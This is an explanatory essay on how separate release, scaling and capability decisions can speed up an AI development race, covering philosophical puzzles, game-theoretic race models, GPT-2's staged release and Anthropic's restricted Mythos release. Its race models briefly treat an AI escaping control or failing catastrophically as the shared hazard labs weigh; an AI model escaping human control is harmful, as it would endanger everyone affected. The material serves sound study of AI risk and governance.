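# How separate release decisions can speed up a technology race

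## Small decisions, races and what acceleration means

A technology race is a contest in which rivals develop similar technology and each gains by being earlier or stronger than the others. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War. Companies and governments are now racing to build artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody in such a race picks its overall speed. A company decides whether to put a finished model on sale, how much computing power to buy for the next one, and whether to give it some new skill. Each is an incremental decision, which means one choice in a sequence, judged against the situation at that moment rather than against the whole sequence. Several such decisions form a compound when their joint effect differs from what each decision-maker weighed. The worry is that a compound of reasonable decisions could bring a dangerous technology sooner than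 any competitor wanted. Economists and philosophers described the general pattern long before anyone applied it to AI.

### A lost railway and a dial with 1,001 settings

*The tyranny of small decisions*, by the economist Alfred Kahn (1966), uses the example of a passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but unlike the alternatives, it ran in every season and in any weather. Travellers went by car, bus or plane when conditions were good and took the train when they were bad. That left the railway with too little revenue to keep the service going. It shut the line in May 1959, according to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), and the commuters were sorry to lose it.

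The travellers had chosen between the train and a car one trip at a time, and had never been asked to choose whether the town should have a railway. No single trip could endanger the line, but the railway had to make one large, all-or-nothing decision based only on the sum of those trips. A traveller who takes the car today also makes it slightly less likely, without meaning to, that there will be a train next year.

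Kahn claimed only that a hundred consumers who each choose an option would not necessarily have voted for the combined result if asked. He proposed checking this by asking each resident how much he would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. The closure was a market failure to the extent that the pledges exceeded what residents actually spent on tickets. The matching question for a technology race is how much speed each competitor would give up if all the others gave up the same. Observing competitors' behavior cannot answer this, because it shows only what they choose while the others remain free to go faster.

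In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) described a trap that a person can fall into alone. A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings differ so little that he cannot feel the difference. Once a week he may advance the dial by one setting, for which he receives $10,000. Each advance is permanent, but before deciding he may try out other settings, so he knows what the high ones feel like. He always has good reason to advance, because the next setting feels the same as the present one and pays more. If he always advances, he ends up with $10 million and in so much pain that he would give back all the money to switch the device off.

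He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Philosophers call such preferences, which run in a circle, intransitive. He therefore cannot rank the settings from best to worst, and if he follows his preference each week, he goes past every tolerable setting.

Philosophers disagree about where his mistake lies. The usual answer, which White (2015) examines and rejects in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, is that he should choose a stopping point at the start, say 300, and keep to it. That is decent advice, but it doesn't explain what a man did wrong if he drifted up to 1,000 without ever making a plan. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman place the fault in the pattern as a whole. The man's aim of a fairly pain-free life is vague and no particular step defeats it, so the sequence can be irrational even though no step in it is. White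 prefers to judge each choice by the plan it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not the man adopted one. The same disagreement applies to companies. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, a critic can condemn a series of product launches without faulting any single launch. On White's view, a particular launch can be at fault because it exceeded a limit that the company should have set but didn't.

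Ithaca lost its railway through the combined decisions of many travellers, while the self-torturer is harmed by the combined effect of his own. One traveller who resolved to take the train every week would not have saved the line, but the self-torturer can save himself by a resolution, without anyone's consent. Groups can fall into his trap too. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), pointed out that a perfectly united community may value both its health and the luxuries whose production slowly poisons it, and may never reach a day on which one more day of indulgence does noticeable harm. By the same reasoning, a developer with no rivals might go further than it would have chosen to go. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor at once, would help this developer only if it also set a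 stopping point.

Neither story involves a race, and the comparison with AI development is inexact in places. The travellers gained nothing by abandoning the train before their neighbours did. The self-torturer can try the dial's highest settings in advance, which no AI developer can do. His steps are also imperceptible, whereas a new model may do things that its predecessor plainly could not. Quinn's puzzle applies best where the danger added by each step is too small to measure, and only evidence about the steps can show whether it is.

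In a classic arms race, both sides spend heavily and neither gains an advantage, but whichever side stops alone loses. An essay in Time, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, disputes the comparison because the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case hurrying can be the losing move even for the fastest runner. It compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that he would at least sprint more carefully than Bob. Whether he is right to run depends on how much safer it is to go slowly, how bad it is to come second and how the rest of the crowd responds, which formal race models are meant to quantify.

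### Decisions to release, to scale and to pursue a capability

A decision to release settles when a model goes out, to whom and in what form. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access:

- fully closed;
- gradual or staged, as when the American company OpenAI let out its text generator GPT-2 in steps during 2019;
- hosted, where people use the model through the developer's own service;
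- cloud-based or through a programming interface, so that outside software can send the model requests;
- downloadable;
- fully open.

The level does not settle who can really use a system. *Beyond Release*, *Beyond Release* (2025)

 adds the resources a system demands, how usable it is and how useful. Open weights, for instance, are trained parameters that anyone can download and run, but if running them takes a room full of costly chips, few people will.

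A good reason to release a model is that the developer learns things from its use that testing does not reveal. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the launch of the GPT-4 model as a balance between limiting risk, allowing good uses and learning from deployment. OpenAI used data from earlier models, including its chatbot ChatGPT, to train GPT-4 to invent fewer facts, and it drew on requests from consenting users to teach the model what to refuse. Releases also bring in money, which pays for the next model.

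A decision to scale sets the size of the next training run, the long computation that adjusts a model's parameters to fit a large amount of data. Larger runs have usually produced more capable models, and the last increase did not end in disaster, so the next one looks sensible. But neither fact shows at what size the danger begins. Developers also know less when they decide to scale than when they decide to release, because they can test a finished model before selling it but can only estimate a model's abilities before training it.

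Pursuing a capability means setting out to build a particular skill, such as operating other software unaided or choosing a military target. The usual reason given for doing so is that someone else will do it anyway. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and the speed of their machines put it at a disadvantage. Two governments that reason this way and suspect each other can end up building the weapons, even though each may well prefer that nobody did.

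A company may train a much larger model without releasing it and use it internally, including for research on the next model. The frontier, meaning the most capable systems whether released or not, can therefore advance quickly even in a year with few product launches.

### How one step bears on the next

The trips of Ithaca's travellers added up in the railway's accounts, but the travellers never reacted to one another. In a technology race, decisions can also change the decisions that follow.

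A release speeds up a race most obviously when a rival responds to it. If one company launches a product and a second brings its own launch forward, the first has less time than it planned for its next round of testing. In the laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the opponent's previous action was the strongest behavioural predictor of unsafe play. OpenAI's evaluation before the GPT-4 launch found that the model's international impact would most likely come through greater demand for competing products in other countries. Rivals cannot respond to a step they never learn of, but concern about rivals can still lead a company to reduce safety. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount how Uber engineers switched off the emergency brake on a self-driving car, partly for fear that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad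 beside competitors' cars. The car killed someone in early 2018, although its sensors had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash.

A release can also change the standard by which people judge the next one. Suppose a developer allows itself any release that raises some measure of risk by no more than 5 per cent. If it compares every release with the same fixed baseline, ten releases can raise the risk by at most 5 per cent in total. If it compares each release with the one before, ten releases may raise the risk by 63 per cent (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63) without breaking the rule. The self-torturer does much the same when he compares each setting with the one below it and never with zero. This can happen without rivals, but rivals can also move the baseline, because a model that would have alarmed people last year looks ordinary once three similar ones are on sale.

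Commitments can also create pressure to release. A company that has ordered chips for an enormous training run must pay for them even if it no longer wants to do the run, and the cheapest course may be to go ahead and sell the result. This pressure comes from the company's own earlier choice and would persist even without competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a military example. The railways of 1914 worked as their builders intended, but on a prominent reading, their interlocking timetables forced European states into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped turn largely defensive moves into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered.

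### Acceleration is a comparison

A decision accelerates a technology if a given capability arrives earlier than it would have had the decision gone differently. If the capability arrives on date *T₁* with the decision and would have arrived on date *T₀* without it, the acceleration is *T₀ − T₁*. A negative figure means that the decision caused a delay. Analysts can observe only *T₁*, so they have to estimate *T₀*. The result also depends on the alternative used for comparison, such as holding a model back for six months or never releasing it.

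OpenAI attempted such an estimate before it launched GPT-4. It used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing would lower safety standards and spread bad norms as well as shorten the time to more powerful AI, which is broader than acceleration in the sense above. This risk was one reason the company gave for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement before the launch. It also recruited forecasters with good track records and asked them how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect indicators of acceleration risk. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would quieter publicity. OpenAI added that recent launches had shown it that quiet publicity can have limited effect when a product makes novel abilities easily accessible, and it called its forecasting method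 experimental. The forecasts concerned indicators, and nobody could check afterwards what would have happened if GPT-4 had launched six months later.

The dates of that same launch show how easily the order of events can mislead us about cause. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks later, but ChatGPT's success did not produce GPT-4, which was already well along when ChatGPT came out. OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 models in August 2022, more than three months earlier. Data from ChatGPT did help to reduce errors in the version of GPT-4 that people eventually used. ChatGPT may also have brought forward or delayed GPT-4's launch, but the order of events cannot settle that. Nor would a slow year after a release prove that the release had accelerated nothing, since the year might otherwise have been slower still.

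The accelerations caused by separate decisions do not simply add up. Suppose one laboratory will reach some capability on 1 March and another on 8 March. If only the first holds off for a year, the second still gets there on 8 March, so the first laboratory's decision to proceed accelerates the capability by a week. If only the second holds off, the capability still arrives on 1 March, so the second laboratory's decision to proceed does not accelerate it at all. If both hold off for a year, the capability arrives a year later. Each laboratory can truthfully report that its own choice made almost no difference. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had cases like this in mind when they warned that changing one actor's behaviour often leaves the level of risk about the same. They compared the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

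## Formal models of why competitors choose more speed than they want jointly

To model a race, economists write down what each competitor gains and risks by going faster. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no competitor would want to change alone. To find how much speed rivalry adds, they can compare the equilibrium speed with the speed the same competitors would pick if one choice had to bind them all. Kahn wanted to make roughly this comparison with prepaid railway tickets.

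*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability it cannot choose and picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team's enmity, e, measures how much it minds losing, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams settles on s = μ/(en), or on full precautions if that figure is above 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams accept a 50 per cent chance of disaster and five teams accept 80 per cent. The paper describes how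 teams might reach this point through a "ratchet effect", each cutting its precautions slightly in response to the others' cuts, but it calculates only the end point. The model also has no timeline, so it cannot show how much earlier the AI arrives.

### What a month of delay is worth to one lab

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the timing of the race over a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N competing laboratories chooses what share of its computing power to devote to research into more capable models, and keeps that share fixed until the period ends. It uses another 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. If any lab's AI escapes control or fails catastrophically, all the labs lose everything.

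Delay can be worthwhile in this model because safety research takes time. Hazard is the chance of a disaster per month, given that none has happened yet. A year of safety research at the 5 per cent level cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. A lab that goes more slowly therefore knows more about how to control each level of capability when it reaches it, but it also spends more months at that level, exposed to the danger from existing models. In Gan's baseline, the benefit of the extra knowledge outweighs the risk from the longer exposure. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and they would not want it whether they decided separately or jointly.

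The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe during the takeoff period is 1 − e^(−H). An H of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 75 per cent. V is the amount by which H falls if all the labs take one month longer. Gan calls this the value of a month and quotes it in per cent, so a V of 1 per cent means that the extra month lowers H by 0.01.

Suppose one lab finishes a month later and the others keep to their schedules. Its AI accounts for only 1/N of the industry's hazard, so H falls by V/N. All N labs benefit from this, but the lab counts only its own benefit when deciding whether to delay.

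A month's delay reduces the value of the lab's expected earnings in two ways. The earnings arrive later, which lowers their present value by the monthly discount rate, r. Delay also reduces the lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, worth Π, that goes to whichever lab ends up leading the market. Gan assumes that each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ (kappa) measures how strongly the market rewards being early. When N equally fast labs each win with probability 1/N, a month's delay lowers the delaying lab's probability by κ(N−1)/N². Every lab also keeps a business worth B if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins. Let π = Π/(Π + NB) be the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The lab's worse odds then reduce its expected earnings by a fraction κ(N−1)π/N.

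The lab accepts the delay only if the benefit is at least as large as the cost:

V/N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle that a month of delay has to clear:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

If a common rule makes every lab finish a month later, H falls by the full V and no lab's odds of winning change. The only loss is from discounting, so the labs jointly accept the delay if V ≥ r.

Gan works this out for three labs with a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, κ = 0.075 and a prize worth three times B, which makes π = 0.5. Nr is then 0.0075 and κ(N−1)π is 0.075, so a racing lab will wait a month only if that cuts cumulative hazard, H, by about 0.083. Under the common rule the hurdle is 0.0025, 33 times lower. If a month's delay would cut H by 0.05, the three labs would accept it together, but none would accept it alone. Most of the racing hurdle comes from the prize, although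 the share of the resulting danger attributed to the prize depends on the order in which the causes are removed.

Each lab in this model foresees the whole takeoff period and weighs its own danger correctly, yet the industry still goes faster than its members want. This result does not depend on any mistake the self-torturer may be making.

### Eighteen months against sixty-nine

Gan's baseline and some variations on it give these results:

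| Who sets the speed | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs under a common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

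Gan assumes that a lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does, so research can continue even when its share of that power is only 0.06 per cent. By the 69th month, that share is larger than all the computing power the lab had at the start.

The first row of the table is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and chose the value of κ that makes the labs in the model do so. The calculation shows how strong the incentive from the prize must be if labs race at that speed, and how much slower they would go by agreement. Because the racing speed is assumed, the calculation cannot show whether real labs race, or how hard. The fitted κ implies that a lab one year ahead of two level rivals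 has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, instead of 33 per cent. That advantage is plausible, but Gan did not estimate it from market data.

The 69 months is best read as the result for one scenario. Milder assumptions shrink the result but don't reverse it. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 1.7 per cent, which is 6.9 times the cut the common rule requires. The common rule lowers the risk of catastrophe to 3.8 per cent. If the racing risk is below about 12 per cent, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed research share.

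Gan also models a requirement that every lab devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5. Racing labs then put all the rest into capability research and leave none for customers. The risk falls from 75 to 54 per cent, or to 4 per cent if a common rule on speed is added. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI and chip companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit speed, so in the model it can make the race less dangerous but gives no lab a reason to slow down.

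### More competitors, and one that holds back

In Gan's baseline, adding labs raises the hurdle from 5.0 per cent a month with two labs to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. Each lab counts a smaller fraction of the total harm and has more rivals from whom it can take the prize. This calculation assumes that the industry's hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard, an individual lab may do less research as the field grows, but the total risk still rises with each lab added, from one to five.

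*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. In the early model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, only weak teams cut corners when each team knows its own capability but not the others', and having more teams makes it less likely that a weak team wins. Extra teams can then reduce the danger, provided that capability matters enough compared with risk-taking.

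Merging labs reduces the number of racers. Unilateral restraint, where one lab slows down and the others stay free to choose, achieves much less in Gan's model. If one of three labs cuts its research share to the common rule's 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 per cent to 35 and the risk falls from 75 per cent to 57. That is 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. More moderate restraint does little better by this measure. If one lab cuts its share to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 68 per cent, whereas the same limit on all three would lower it to 52.

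The other two labs slow down because their chances of winning have improved, so a further month's lead adds proportionally less to what they expect to earn. If the prize were worth less than three times B, they would instead speed up when the first lab slowed down slightly.

The effect on dates is smaller still. Under Gan's formula for arrival times, labs with a 35 per cent research share finish after about 20 months. The restrained lab therefore postpones the end of the takeoff period by only about two months when it gives up nearly all its research, while the common rule postpones it by 51 months. Most of the fall in risk comes from the restrained lab's own AI, which accounts for a third of the danger at the start. That part of the benefit would disappear if only the most advanced lab's AI could cause a catastrophe.

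### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, the race slows to the pace a common rule would set, even without the rule, if every lab publishes each research finding immediately. The labs then all work from the same knowledge and finish on the same day. A lab that does extra research brings that day forward for its rivals as much as for itself, so it cannot get ahead, and the prize no longer affects how much research it does.

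Publication also corrects how the lab counts hazard. In the private race, a lab that finished a month sooner kept the whole month's gain but counted only V/N of the hazard. With publication, its research moves the common date by only 1/N as much as it would have moved the lab's own date, and raises the hazard by the same fraction of V. The lab now weighs equal fractions of the benefit and the hazard, so it stops speeding up where V equals r.

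Real releases fall short of this. Most put a product on sale without disclosing how the company made it, and even open weights can come without the methods used to produce them. A company that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes, and it still gains from speed in research it never publishes. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read the published findings too.

Another reason for caution is that Gan defines the labs' pooled effort as the average of their research shares, so three labs that pool all their findings advance no faster than one lab would at the same share. This definition excludes the possibility that publication could speed up research by saving labs from repeating one another's work or by letting them combine ideas. The result shows that openness removes the reward for being ahead, but it does not settle whether openness would slow AI down.

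### Two firms that can slow down and speed up again

The labs in Gan's model choose a speed once and never react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that watch each other and can at any moment choose any speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or of institutions, rises at a steady speed g, slower than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while neither firm's capability exceeds the threshold. Once either does, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the hazard depends on how far the more advanced firm is above the threshold. The firms are "pacing" when both stay exactly level with the threshold.

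A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises, with α larger than β. Profits grow at α − β when both firms race and at g(α − β) when both pace. Racing together therefore adds (1−g)(α−β) to their growth, which they must weigh against the danger. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give endless racing the same value as it has under the true, changing hazard.

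If the effective hazard is below (1−g)(α−β), both firms do better by racing, and permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium. If a leading firm's rival will race whatever happens, the leader gives up growth of (1−g)α by slowing to the threshold's speed. This loss is larger than in the first case because the rival no longer slows in response. The leader gains from slowing, even for a while, only if the effective hazard is above (1−g)α, and then pacing is an equilibrium but endless racing is not. Between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

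In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, which falls in the middle range. They set α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, which puts the range's boundaries at 0.5 and 1. As a multiple of a firm's starting rate of profit, pacing together from a tie at the threshold is worth 0.40 and racing together is worth 0.345, so both firms would rather pace together. But a leader that slows down while its rival is committed to racing gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced too, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

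Simpler games produce a similar pattern. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares two players who each either build a superintelligent AI or hold off. At a low probability of doom, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither built. At a higher probability, each player prefers to hold off if the other will, which makes the game a stag hunt. The switch comes at a 10 per cent probability of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also changes as the maximum risk of disaster rises. At first only unsafe play is stable, then both safe and unsafe play are, and finally only safe play is.

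Whether firms pace themselves also depends on how far capability is ahead of safety at the start. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even firms that follow the pacing strategy stop waiting for safety to catch up once the gap is large enough. Closing such a gap would take a long pause, during which firms would lose growth while existing models remained hazardous, so racing on becomes the better choice. Repeated steps past the threshold can therefore bring firms to a point where they are no longer willing to pause. Faster safety progress, greater danger and greater patience about profits all make pacing easier to sustain.

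### What the firms can see of each other

In the middle range of hazard, each firm paces itself because the other would start racing if it did not. This threat is weaker when a firm can advance in secret. Fudenberg and Koh model internal use as a fixed lag, L, between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that abandons pacing then races unobserved for a time L and builds a lead of L(1−g), which it keeps even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. In the middle range, provided the hazard stays below a ceiling, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than a certain length. They cannot sustain it at any lag when the effective hazard is low, and can do so at every lag when it is high. An outside evaluator who works inside the companies and reports on their unreleased models would in effect shorten the lag.

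Visibility matters even more when a firm that stops cannot start again. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) had examined this case two months earlier. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which a firm would stop if it judged each further step as though its rival's technology would stay where it is. Such a firm always overestimates what the next step will earn, because its rival is also advancing, but eventually the risk of disaster outweighs even the overestimated gain. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, this limit disappears, and there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

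More information can also make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make an early stop harder to sustain, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger was lowest when no team knew anything about capabilities, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. Teams in their model could use the information only to compete, while firms in *Racing to Ruin* can also use it to reward restraint.

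This ability to respond explains much of the disagreement between the two 2026 accounts of pacing. Gan's labs cannot punish a lab that breaks a promise to go slowly, so voluntary pledges fail and only a binding rule or complete openness reduces the speed. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up, so restraint is self-enforcing under some conditions. However, each firm in their model has only one rival, and the safety threshold rises at a speed that nobody chooses. The danger also depends only on the leader's position, so a follower that pauses makes nobody safer. Gan's model allows for more labs and lets each one's AI add to the danger, but it fixes every lab's speed for the entire period. Real companies change their plans after seeing what others do, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, but several of them are racing, as in Gan's model, and they see one another's work late and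 incompletely.

### Do private and social speeds really differ?

In a May 2025 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Matthew Barnett denied that AI companies face a coordination problem of this sort. Barnett argued that an AI that destroyed the world would kill the engineers and investors behind it, so the harm would not fall only on outsiders, as a factory's pollution can. The main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical advances, would also spread far beyond the winning lab. Barnett concluded that labs differ about speed because they disagree on the facts, above all on how steeply the risk rises with capability. Barnett later granted that a slight lead can make the difference between huge profits and bankruptcy, but doubted that this moves companies far from the speed that would be best for society.

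Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, argued that a lab considers only the risk it adds to what its competitors already pose. It can accept a small increase in risk to gain a lead, and its rivals then judge their own next increase against a worse baseline. Repeated steps like these can raise the total risk very high. Shulman did not think that most companies wanted a permanent ban, but he thought the leaders who expect to build very powerful AI would want a year or two for safety testing if competition allowed it.

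Gan's model shows that a shared risk of catastrophe is not enough to align the labs' interests. As Barnett says, a catastrophe takes everything from every lab, including the one that caused it. But each lab counts only its own loss and ignores the equal losses of the others, so the hurdle is higher when labs race than when they decide jointly. Even without a prize for speed, the racing hurdle would be Nr, compared with a joint hurdle of r.

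Barnett's case that rivalry distorts the pace only a little depends on the level of risk. In Gan's model, if racing carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a month's delay at the racing speed cuts cumulative hazard by 0.63 per cent. At a 5 per cent chance the cut is 0.31 per cent, barely above the 0.25 per cent at which the labs would jointly stop slowing down. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates between 5 and 10 per cent, though not for a takeoff at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms also do not object to racing when the effective hazard is low. Someone who puts the danger that low can accept these models and still agree with Barnett, but at 25 per cent the models support Shulman.

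These comparisons concern what the labs want jointly, which may not be what society wants. Gan counts only the labs' own payoffs, and a catastrophe would do far more harm to everyone else. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) places a value on survival which implies that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's income per head. Counting the harm to people outside the labs would favour a slower pace than the common rule, although counting the patients who would benefit from earlier cures would favour a faster one. None of the race models calculates the net effect.

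Barnett argued that if labs wanted everyone to slow down, they would lobby for it while going as fast as they could in the meantime, and in 2025 Barnett knew of no such lobbying. Some has appeared since. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. In September Amodei publicly called for pacing, and the heads of other American AI companies soon backed the idea. These statements are evidence against Barnett's view that labs do not collectively want to go much slower, but they are not conclusive. Critics replied that government limits could mainly protect the established companies and their profits, which would give those companies a reason to ask for limits whatever they believed about the danger.

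## Staged release: what it has meant and what models say about it

Competing developers choose how fast to build a model and how fast to release it once it is finished. In a staged release, the developer gives access in steps, with time to learn between them. OpenAI made the practice well known in 2019 as a way to limit misuse. Staged release can also affect the race, because rivals see each step.

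### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2 predicted the next word of a text and could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 and published a paper about it, but withheld the full model of 1.5 billion parameters, the training data and the training code. It released a smaller version with about a twelfth as many parameters. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. It knew that some researchers could rebuild the full model, but expected its decision to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

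In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, it introduced the plan to release larger and larger versions and the name "staged release".

| Step in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | Misuse risk well below the full model's; many others could already train something similar |
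| August | 774 million | Little sign of misuse, several useful applications, and findings from research partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | Only slightly more convincing than the August model; still no strong evidence of misuse; useful for building detectors |

Four research institutions studied the larger versions before the public could use them. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers in a Cornell study found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but considered that rate too low to rely on without other evidence.

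OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported some talk of misuse, mostly among people with little technical skill, and attributed it to press coverage of the February announcement. They warned that they could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing. The lack of visible misuse also does not prove that the delay prevented any.

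The delay did not stop others from building the model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided against publishing his version after talking to other researchers, but two researchers from Brown University published theirs. One of them, Vanya Cohen, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

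OpenAI concluded that coordinating releases among developers was difficult but possible. Before announcing GPT-2, it had not known how soon other laboratories would publish similar models, and afterwards it could rarely find out how far they had got in replicating it. By November, others had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI still completed its staged release, to give later developers one full example to learn from.

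### From smaller models to fewer users

The staged release of GPT-2 gave everyone a weaker model first. Most leading models now run on their developers' own servers, so a developer can instead give a few people access to the full model, watch how they use it and withdraw access if something goes wrong. A developer that has published the weights can't watch how people use them or take them back. A leak can also disrupt the planned order of the stages. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked 12 days later.

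On 7 April 2026, the American developer Anthropic limited a new model to selected users. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased general-purpose model that the company thought could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Attackers with such a model could break into systems that nobody had yet repaired. Anthropic therefore gave it to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Cisco, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that defenders would have what it called a "head start". Anthropic did not plan to offer this model to the public, according to a statement quoted by the technology blog WaveSpeed, but hoped eventually to make models of the same class safe for wide use.

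The partners soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) records that the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations on 2 June. Finding a flaw protects users only once someone repairs it and they install the repair, and the count does not show how many of the flaws had reached that stage.

A week later, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic put a model called Fable 5 on general release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and a new version of Mythos were the same model with different safeguards. If someone asks Fable 5 about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, another model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In October Anthropic set up three tiers of access to its models' advanced cyber abilities. Security professionals can apply for these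 tiers.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that in April Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for public release. The short interval could mean either that the company built better safeguards quickly or that competition made it more willing to accept the ones it had.

### The case for small steps, and the reply

OpenAI came to use the term "iterative deployment" for its policy of releasing successive models and learning from their use. Defenders of this policy argue that people adapt to a technology only after they encounter it. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that GPT-2's nine-month release would give the public time to become warier of what they read. Faults also appear while a model is still too weak to do much damage, and its developer can correct them in the next one.

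The defenders also argue that holding back models could lead to a larger jump later. A company that stops releasing models may go on building them for internal use. If it did so for three years and then released the result, the public would get three years of progress at once.

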